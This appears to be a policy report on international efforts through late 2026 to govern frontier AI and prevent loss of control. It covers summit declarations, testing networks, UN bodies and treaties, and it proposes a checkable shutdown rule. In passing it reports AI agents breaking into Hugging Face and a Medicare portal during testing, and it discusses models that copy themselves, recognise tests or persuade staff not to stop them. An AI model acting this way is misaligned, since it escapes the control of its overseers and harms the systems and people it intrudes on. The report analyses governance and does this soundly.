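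The argument that China is seeking influence rests on the content of its proposals. At the same conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and the trainees may well go home familiar with Chinese models and standards. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards, and compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links WAICO to Beijing's ambition to lead on global standards and infrastructure. Tanner and colleagues similarly see an attempt to build alternative institutions.

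China also has an interest in access to technology, because it depends on advanced chips that the United States restricts. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that on 16 November, two days before the APEC leaders met, the United States tightened its rules again to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres abroad. China would gain from any international norm against withholding technology. It got little from APEC, where ministers endorsed sharing technology only if it was voluntary and "on mutually acceptable terms".

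Another, less cynical explanation for WAICO's emphasis on training and access is that many poorer countries worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, and China has offered them what they asked for. In consultations before a UN meeting in July, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI skills first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and argued that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His statement supports wider participation but doesn't specify what the participants should forbid.

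Speeches and training courses require little of Beijing, so they fit either reading. Rules that slow down Chinese companies would be better evidence. China is willing to impose such rules. It already requires every public chatbot to pass a political test before launch, although this burdens an industry it badly wants to succeed. It does not require a similar test for deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown, even though Chinese researchers have already designed one.

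## What have governments agreed to do together?

China does not require companies to test for loss of control, but in November 2023 it joined the United States in signing the first international text to mention this danger. Governments have since held three more global AI summits, linked their testing institutes in a network, and set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue at the United Nations. In November 2026, meetings in Paris and Barbados produced two more declarations. All of this is voluntary, and governments did not keep their most specific promise, which was to work out when AI becomes too dangerous.

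### Bletchley names the danger

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023*. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Russia did not.

The signers recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They thought it might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning misaligned AI. Many politicians had until then treated misaligned AI as science fiction, so getting both the United States and China to sign a statement about it was an achievement.

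However, the signers promised very little. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, study them together, and each develop policies suited to their own circumstances. A government could do all of this by paying for some research. The signers also agreed to meet again.

On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that states should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was more practical than anything in the declaration, but it depended on the companies' goodwill, and they were slow to give the British institute early access.

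### Seoul's promise to define thresholds

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024. It produced three main texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which is mostly a statement of principles, with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more ambitious statement. China attended their meeting but did not sign. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to twenty.

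The ministers agreed to work together to identify thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation. They planned to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Their examples of severe risks included AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, and AI that can evade human oversight, or tends to, by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. A treaty against AI takeover would need roughly this kind of threshold, and the United States, Britain, France, India and Japan all agreed in 2024 to look for one.

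Governments published no shared threshold before the French summit nine months later, and the summit's statement does not contain one. This was partly because the scientific question was hard and partly because, by the deadline, the United States had a new president with little interest in the project. The EU has a compute threshold, but it triggers duties for developers and does not mark a level of danger. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has red lines that do, but they do not bind any government.

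The companies had also each promised to publish a safety plan by the French summit, set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. In November 2024 the British institute held a conference in San Francisco to help companies design these plans, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Only twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, so some of the twenty signers may never have published one.

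The published plans let outsiders compare a company's behaviour with what it said it would do, but they are a poor substitute for a common limit because each company judges itself against thresholds it can rewrite. The signers include a few Chinese developers, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

### Paris turns to investment

France and India chaired the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, and France renamed it the AI Action Summit. Much of the news was about money, including €109 billion of private investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisers put a session on the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Companies had promised in Seoul to have their safety plans ready for Paris, but the organisations taking part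 hastily arranged the presentations about such plans in hotels around the city.

The signers called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and for attention to jobs, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. On frontier risks, they praised the two earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. Ali Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the statement contains nothing concrete on AI safety. The statement also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which many of the same governments had commissioned.

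The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the summit text, and ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* puts the total at 60, including organisations. China, India, Japan and Australia signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, also thought the text too weak, and Knott quotes his complaint that it ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley.

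RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain's refusal could be a sign that it would defend the work begun at Bletchley. Later evidence is mixed, since Britain kept funding its institute but delayed its AI bill.

### New Delhi gets everyone to sign

The fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its declaration. The Indian hosts organised the text around seven themes, including access to computing power, skills, science and energy efficiency. The declaration covers another theme, secure and trustworthy AI, in general terms. It mentions a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of testing tools and good practice, and describes its initiatives as voluntary.

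Developers made separate promises in New Delhi to publish summaries of how people use their models, with personal details removed, and to test the models in more languages. These promises are worthwhile, but much easier to keep than the Seoul promise not to build a model whose risks they cannot control.

The declaration's wide support is weak evidence that its signers agreed on much. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, announced at the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI", then endorsed the text. He could do so because it required nothing of the United States. In 2023 governments including the United States and China signed a short text about catastrophic harm, but by 2026 getting those two rivals to sign meant writing mostly about other subjects. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

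### A network of testers

The most practical cooperation has been among officials who test models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, which PauseAI called a missed opportunity because relations between China and the United States matter so much for AI safety.

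The founding statement lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on how to interpret tests, and helping other countries take part. It qualifies each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member that withheld a worrying test result would not be breaking a promise. Members have a reason to be cautious, because test results can contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack.

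One of the network's joint tests examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Six other members took part, and the United States was the only one of the network's ten members not listed as a participant. The testers gave more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, from French and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Another AI model marked the answers, and people checked them.

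The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI marker and the human checkers sometimes disagreed, more often in some languages than in others. Two countries could therefore run the same test on the same model and report different scores.

That finding matters for any future agreement about takeover, even though the test was about misuse. If a treaty banned models that scored above some level on a self-replication test, its members would first have to agree on how to run and grade the test. Otherwise every dispute about compliance would become an argument over how the testing was done. A later joint exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking, which are different risks from loss of control.

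In early 2026, members agreed on several basic points about testing methods, listed in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should decide in advance what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and read records of what the model did. Members had not agreed on how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and permissions, rather than just the model inside it. They also disagreed about whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Such a theory is hard to do without when testing for loss of control, because nobody can wait for the harm to happen and then work backwards.

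The members completed their first guide for outside testers in 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping proper logs. In a companion piece, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive details. This work is slow, but a serious treaty would depend on it. The members plan to work on agents next.

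### Why the network dropped "safety" from its name

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

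Critics suspect that the members dropped the word "safety" because the Trump administration disliked it and they wanted to keep the United States in the group. The timing supports this suspicion, since Britain and the United States had both removed the word from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The group's stated purpose also changed. In 2024 the members aimed to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm". The 2025 announcement is about measuring what models can do, and it presents public trust mainly as a way to get more people to use AI.

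The official explanation has some merit, though. Most of what the network had produced by then was about how to run tests, so the new name describes its work more accurately than the old one. If the change did keep American testers involved, it may have been worth making. The drawback is that no intergovernmental body outside the UN now has the job of deciding what to do about a dangerous result.

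### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include countries the network leaves out. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its job is to review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, in reports that inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

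The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week that OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet. The panel presented a preliminary report there, warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked delegates to turn broad participation into concrete action on safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

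The panel has since published two short briefs, which is fast for a new UN body. The first, on misaligned agents, came out two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The second, from November, is about how countries can test AI for themselves, including in their own languages, where models often perform worse and can be less safe.

Neither body has any power over states or companies. The panel cannot demand documents, enter a laboratory or test a model. Delegates at the dialogue can discuss rules but not adopt them. Their main advantage is breadth. Guterres later noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in a discussion of AI governance, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A treaty would eventually need those countries, if only to stop a developer from moving its computers somewhere without rules. But two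 governments and perhaps ten companies will make the most important decisions of the next few years, and the UN bodies give the other countries no way to influence them.

### The autumn of 2026

The summer's break-ins brought the subject back to world leaders. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 of them raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's yearly meeting in September 2026, up from three in 2017. Several AI executives were also asking for a slowdown, but Guterres warned on 16 September that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

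Five days later, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, issued by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. France did not sign at first, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron had his own declaration.

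### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most of them by video. Six countries signed the Paris Call that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four research and civil society groups signed too, including Bengio's LawZero, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

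The list of signatories kept changing. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer included Sakana AI. By 23 November, Macron claimed that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

The Paris Call addresses loss of control more directly than any summit text since Seoul. It has three main parts:

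- The signers will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to misuse and to "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
- Developers will disclose their models' known risks and build ways to shut the models down, "including during training and internal use". They will support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
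- Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents, including what the text calls "AI control incidents", and protect whistleblowers.

The commitments clearly reflect the summer's incidents. The promise about internal use covers research models like those behind the Hugging Face attack, which pre-release testing missed. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed. Sharing alerts would also help countries such as Australia, which heard late about the Medicare break-in.

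Most of the promises have loopholes, however. Developers need only be able to shut down operations "within their control", which excludes a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers. The signers commit to "strict compliance" with standards set or recognised by national authorities, but many of the signing countries have no such standards for frontier AI. They agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents "would help", not to create one. The common framework does not exist yet. Ministers promised in Seoul to work on shared thresholds, and thirty months later a smaller group promised to start on something similar.

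In the French presidency's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signers call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Dutch version has the same wording, but the Canadian version omits "verification", which shows how delicate the drafting was. In the versions that include the word, it appears in a description of the day's discussions, and none of the commitments mention it.

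*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth, and notes that the signers set no shared risk limits. At least as important are the absences. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Meta's absence is unsurprising because its head is among those who want to develop AI at full speed, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026). SpaceX and xAI were also missing from the published lists, even though executives linked to SpaceX have urged a slowdown.

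Britain wants to raise the subject at the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so this would at least present the Call's ideas to the governments that matter most.

### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, which issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, the document mainly urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to build and manage AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power.

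Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She presumably meant the Finnish and Norwegian text. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, also linked that text to the summit.

Mottley agreed that a frontier company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Liability might make companies more careful, if a Barbadian court could collect from them. The switch would protect Barbados from a model that its own banks and ministries relied on, but it wouldn't stop an agent attacking a Barbadian bank from a server in another country.

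Macron suggested by video that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market. This would attach a consequence to a voluntary text, and it would work best in a large market such as the EU, which already has the legal means to do it. The eighteen governments that Macron says have signed could start without waiting for the United States or China, but none has announced that it will.

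Guterres made the largest request, asking UN members for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these things. *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (Euronews, 2026) and reports from other outlets said he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year. The formal call from Bridgetown asked members only to "begin discussions".

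The next day Guterres took the idea to the UN Security Council, where he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he renewed his call for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, but he did not use that phrase about frontier AI. He left open whether the framework would be a treaty, a resolution or another set of guidelines, perhaps because asking for a treaty would have lost him US support immediately.

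Guterres's proposal is the first from a UN secretary-general to combine common standards for frontier AI with independent oversight of developers' safety. But it sets no limits on what anyone may build and no penalties, and only states can put it into effect. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. After that, someone else will have to persuade the US government, which voted against appointing the UN panel's members, to accept a UN framework.

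### How the arrangements score

The table shows how each arrangement does on the five tests from the start of the report. A promise to define a limit later does not count as a limit.

| Arrangement | Defined limit | Binds states | Covers leading developers | Verification | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | US and China both signed | None | None |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | No; thresholds promised but never set | No | US but not China | None | None |
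| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Each company sets its own | No | Most Western developers and a few Chinese ones | Companies publish their own plans | None |
| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No | No | China but not the US | None | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | No | US and China both signed | None | None |
| Network of institutes, since 2024 | No | No | US but not China | Joint work on test methods, but no checks on compliance | None |
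| UN panel and dialogue, since 2025 | No | No | Open to all states; companies attend the dialogue | The panel reviews evidence but cannot demand it | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | No; a common framework promised | No | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta | Independent evaluation where "appropriate" | None |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 2026 | No | No | Addressed to governments and companies in general | None | None |

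Coverage is the only test that any arrangement comes close to passing, and the texts with the widest coverage require the least. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which contain almost no commitments that either country could break. The Seoul ministers' statement and the Paris Call are more demanding, and each lacks the signature of at least one of the two countries.

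### What voluntary cooperation has achieved

These efforts have still changed some things. By early 2026 about a dozen governments had institutes for testing frontier models, up from none in early 2023, and the institutes' staff were comparing methods. Governments that disagree about most of AI policy have also endorsed a common description of the danger, and the International AI Safety Report gives them shared evidence to debate.

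Some voluntary promises have also become law. The safety plans that companies promised in Seoul were an experiment, but by 2025 both the EU's Code of Practice and California's Senate Bill 53 expected large developers to have such plans. Legislators could write these rules more easily because companies had already agreed to make safety plans and shown that they could.

Events in the same period give little reason to think that voluntary commitments restrain a company under pressure. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments, yet in the summer of 2026 it kept running its tests for weeks despite the warning signs. No international arrangement required it to warn anyone, and no foreign official had the right to ask what was happening.

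Supporters of the gradual approach can reply that many treaties grew out of years of loose cooperation, and that a premature agreement might have fixed the wrong limit. A threshold written in early 2025 would probably have needed revision by now. The difficulty is that AI capabilities are advancing quickly. At the doubling rate AISI estimated in May 2026, the length of hacking tasks models could complete grew about twentyfold between the Paris summit in February 2025, when the Seoul thresholds were due, and the Paris Call in November 2026.

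## Why have shared ethical principles not become enforceable limits?

Before the first AI safety summit, governments had already agreed on several ethical principles for AI. Principles such as human oversight last much longer than numerical thresholds, which can go out of date within months. Nearly all governments accept that people should stay in charge of AI, but they have agreed only on the wording. To make it an enforceable limit, they would have to decide which systems it covers, what counts as control and who checks compliance, and their interests conflict on all three.

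### What most governments have endorsed

The first intergovernmental standard on AI was the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles. It asks those who build and run AI to provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human agency and oversight". In 2024 the OECD's members added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents by then, including the EU. China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders welcomed a version of the principles in June 2019.

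A 2024 change may have weakened the text. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, notes that "human agency and oversight" replaced "human determination". "Determination" suggests that a person decides, while "oversight" could mean that a person only watches.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, recommends that a person should make the final decision where the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake (*Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). People may hand over control in limited contexts, but an AI system "can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". Read literally, this rules out a takeover. All 193 member states adopted the text in November 2021, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The United States was not a member then. It rejoined in 2023 and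 is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

A state that ignores the OECD's or UNESCO's AI principles breaks no law and faces no penalty. The OECD describes its recommendations as "not legally binding", though it expects adherents to do their best to follow them. One of its committees must report on how governments are using the principles within five years of a revision, and at least every ten years after that. UNESCO's members apply their text "on a voluntary basis", and UNESCO offers them a method for assessing how ready they are to do so.

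UNESCO's text also advises against using AI for mass surveillance. China, which backed the text, runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, many of them with facial recognition. Its government can call this ordinary policing, and nobody has the authority to rule otherwise.

The principles have still helped people write laws. The OECD's definition of an AI system, for example, appears almost word for word in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and negotiators of any future treaty could start from it too.

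### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It describes the convention as the first legally binding treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026).

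Governments that join the treaty must take measures to protect human dignity, privacy, equality and democratic processes when organisations develop or use AI. They must make sure that someone is accountable for harm and that victims can complain. They must also have a system for managing AI's risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". Finally, they must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, which is the closest the treaty comes to a prohibition. Each government decides which uses those are and need not ban any of them.

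The treaty does not mention takeover or loss of control. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the duty to manage risks covers both, since a takeover would end democracy. But the treaty exempts much of the work that might lead to a takeover. It excludes national defence altogether, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect other international law.

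The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents obtained private data during a test. The treaty may reach further here than the EU's AI Act, because the Act's research exemption has led lawyers to doubt that the Act applies.

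The treaty also gives governments more discretion over private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, governments can either apply the treaty's obligations or take other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025). Norway chose to apply the obligations, the EU is doing so through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public bodies and companies to the treaty's negotiation by states within the Council of Europe.

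Each government must report within two years of joining the treaty, and periodically after that, on what it has done. It must also give an independent domestic body the power to oversee compliance. Representatives of the member governments will meet to discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes. The treaty provides for no international inspectors and sets no penalty for breaking it. A government can leave in less than four months.

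On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, so the treaty was not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. Even if these conditions were met on 15 December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

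Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the treaty into force by ratifying alongside the EU, but this would not add any frontier developers. China has not signed. Because it did not help draft the treaty, it could join only after the treaty entered into force, and only if the existing parties unanimously agreed to invite it.

| | Defined limit | Binds states | Covers leading developers | Verification | Consequences |
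|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | No | No | US adheres; China endorsed the G20 version | Periodic review of how governments use them | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation | No, though it advises against a few uses | No | China, but not the US, adopted it in 2021 | Voluntary self-assessment | None |
| Council of Europe Convention | No | Yes once in force, but only those that ratify | US signed but has not ratified; China is outside | Governments' own reports and domestic oversight bodies | None |

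The Convention improves on the two recommendations because it would create legal duties. But even if every signatory ratified it, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a government had broken it, because words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" qualify many of the duties.

### Turning "human control" into a rule

To enforce the principle that AI must remain under human control, negotiators would need to turn it into a rule that can be checked, for example by an inspector at a data centre.

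Negotiators would have to choose which AI systems enforceable limits cover, so that hacking agents are inspected, for example, but spam filters are not. Training compute is the easiest way to separate them, but the EU and South Korea already use different thresholds, and either could miss a small model with powerful tools. Negotiators could use a test of dangerous abilities instead, but the testing institutes have found it hard to get comparable results even among allies.

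Exemptions would cause worse arguments. The major military powers would probably want to exempt their own weapons and intelligence systems. Companies would want to exempt internal research, although research models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Open-weight models are harder still to regulate, because a developer cannot stop copies running on other people's computers. A strict rule would therefore forbid publishing the weights of any model it covered. China would probably refuse, since its companies publish many of their best models, and France might object on behalf of Mistral.

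Negotiators would then need to define control. It could mean that a person approves each action, but an agent may take thousands of actions in an hour, and people who approve thousands of requests stop reading them. It could mean that the system never resists its operators. This is close to what people worried about takeover want, but nobody can yet examine a model and confirm it. It could also mean that people can stop the system, which is the easiest definition to check because an inspector could arrive unannounced, order a halt and time it.

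Even this simple check needs a standard of reliability. If a developer passes 20 shutdown drills out of 20, the shutdown's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the shutdown fails less than 1% of the time, the developer would have to pass about 300 drills in a row. The drills would also have to resemble a real emergency, which is doubtful when models can recognise tests.

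OpenAI might well have passed such drills in June 2026, yet its staff took weeks to understand what its agents were doing. A useful rule would therefore also require developers to record which outside computers their agents contact and to report any unauthorised contact quickly.

Somebody must also judge whether a developer has complied. The company knows its own systems best, but it has the most to gain from a favourable answer. A national regulator is more independent, though a foreign rival would suspect it of going easy on its own industry. International inspectors would be more credible, but they might see trade secrets or classified work. The Trump administration, which rejects global governance of AI, would be unlikely to let them in, and China also has secrets to protect. Technical verification might reduce how much inspectors need to see.

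With these choices made, the rule might read:

> A developer that runs a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including for internal research, must be able to stop every copy within ten minutes of an order. It must record every outside computer the model contacts and report any unauthorised contact within 24 hours. International inspectors may order a test stop at any time.

An inspector could apply this rule, though every number in it is open to dispute. It also covers much less than the principle did. It would not apply to a smaller model, or to an agent that persuaded staff not to give the order. It also would not help a society that depended on AI too heavily to switch it off.

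A government that endorses a shared ethical principle can assume its own systems already comply. Once the principle becomes an enforceable rule, the government finds out whether they do and what it would have to give up to comply. The countries with the leading developers would have to give up the most, and no treaty on frontier AI can work without them.

### Red lines

Some campaigners want governments to set aside general principles and agree on a few things that AI must never do. The best-known attempt is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which opened during the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. According to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), more than 200 prominent people signed the original letter, including ten Nobel laureates as well as scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The organisers now count more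 than 300 prominent supporters and 90 organisations.

In 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The campaign's letter cites experts' warnings that people will find it increasingly hard to keep meaningful control of AI in the coming years. The same month, senior officials and executives told UN meetings that AI needed more international scrutiny (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). But by early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any such limits.

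In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, met in Beijing and proposed five limits on AI. One would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help, and another would bar them from unduly increasing their own power.

A sceptic can object that red lines are either too vague to enforce or too narrow to matter. A ban on "unduly" gaining power is vague because an agent may need passwords to do its job, and no inspector could say how many are too many. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself is clear, but governments have little wish to allow that anyway, and the ban would not restrict what frontier developers already do.

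A limit on self-replication seems more promising, but it has the same problem. Banning models that can copy themselves would outlaw some that people have already downloaded, as the Fudan University tests showed. It would be easier to get agreement on banning only those that copy themselves without permission, since no company says it wants that, but inspectors might not discover a breach until after the copy had escaped.

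Supporters have a fairly good answer to the charge of vagueness. Governments could pair each forbidden outcome with an earlier warning sign that testers can measure, as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did with its yellow and red lines. They could also regulate how companies work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways outsiders can verify and audit. An auditor can check whether a company ran a required test before continuing training, even if experts disagree about what the result means. However, a rule that halts training at an early warning sign costs the developer money before anything has gone wrong, so companies and their governments would resist it much more than a distant red line.

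A ban that starts out narrow can grow. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, and it had no inspectors. Governments built on it to make the Chemical Weapons Convention 68 years later, but AI is developing far too fast to wait that long.

A single legal system can turn a principle into an enforceable limit much more quickly. UNESCO's text advises against using AI for social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating them worse for it. The EU banned the practice in its 2024 AI Act, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It could do this because it already had a legislature, regulators and courts, and because few companies wanted to sell social scoring in Europe. A limit that stopped companies from building more capable models would face far more opposition, and no world legislature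 exists to impose it.

### What existing international law can contribute

General international law already applies to governments, so they might not need a new treaty to begin restraining AI. In September 2026, Koh and Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI make international legal efforts to regulate it urgent. Harold Koh, who was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, has helped organise similar work on hacking.

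During the COVID-19 pandemic, Koh and other lawyers formed the Oxford Process, which states how existing law applies to cyber operations. Its first statement was a short list of protections for the health sector, and its second covered vaccine research. More than 130 international lawyers signed them, according to Just Security. In Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh recalls that official efforts to develop such norms "were all stalemated", so the lawyers went ahead without them. The group also plans to address AI.

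It would have plenty of existing law to apply. Another article in Just Security points out that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology. The International Court of Justice has held, for example, that the ban on the use of force applies to all weapons, however they work.

A rule about harm to other states is probably more useful against runaway agents. In 1949 the same court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. If the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was running on American computers, Australia could argue that the United States had a duty to take reasonable steps against such break-ins. But Australia would have to show what the US government knew and when, and OpenAI itself learned of the break-in only in August. Some governments, including Britain's, also doubt that this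 duty is binding in cyberspace yet.

A statement by leading lawyers could help with both problems by setting out what reasonable care requires of a country with frontier developers, such as making them report break-ins by their AI agents within a day. A government without a reporting rule would find it harder to claim ignorance. The statement would not be legally binding, but other governments could cite it in a complaint, and courts sometimes consult such work when the law is unclear.

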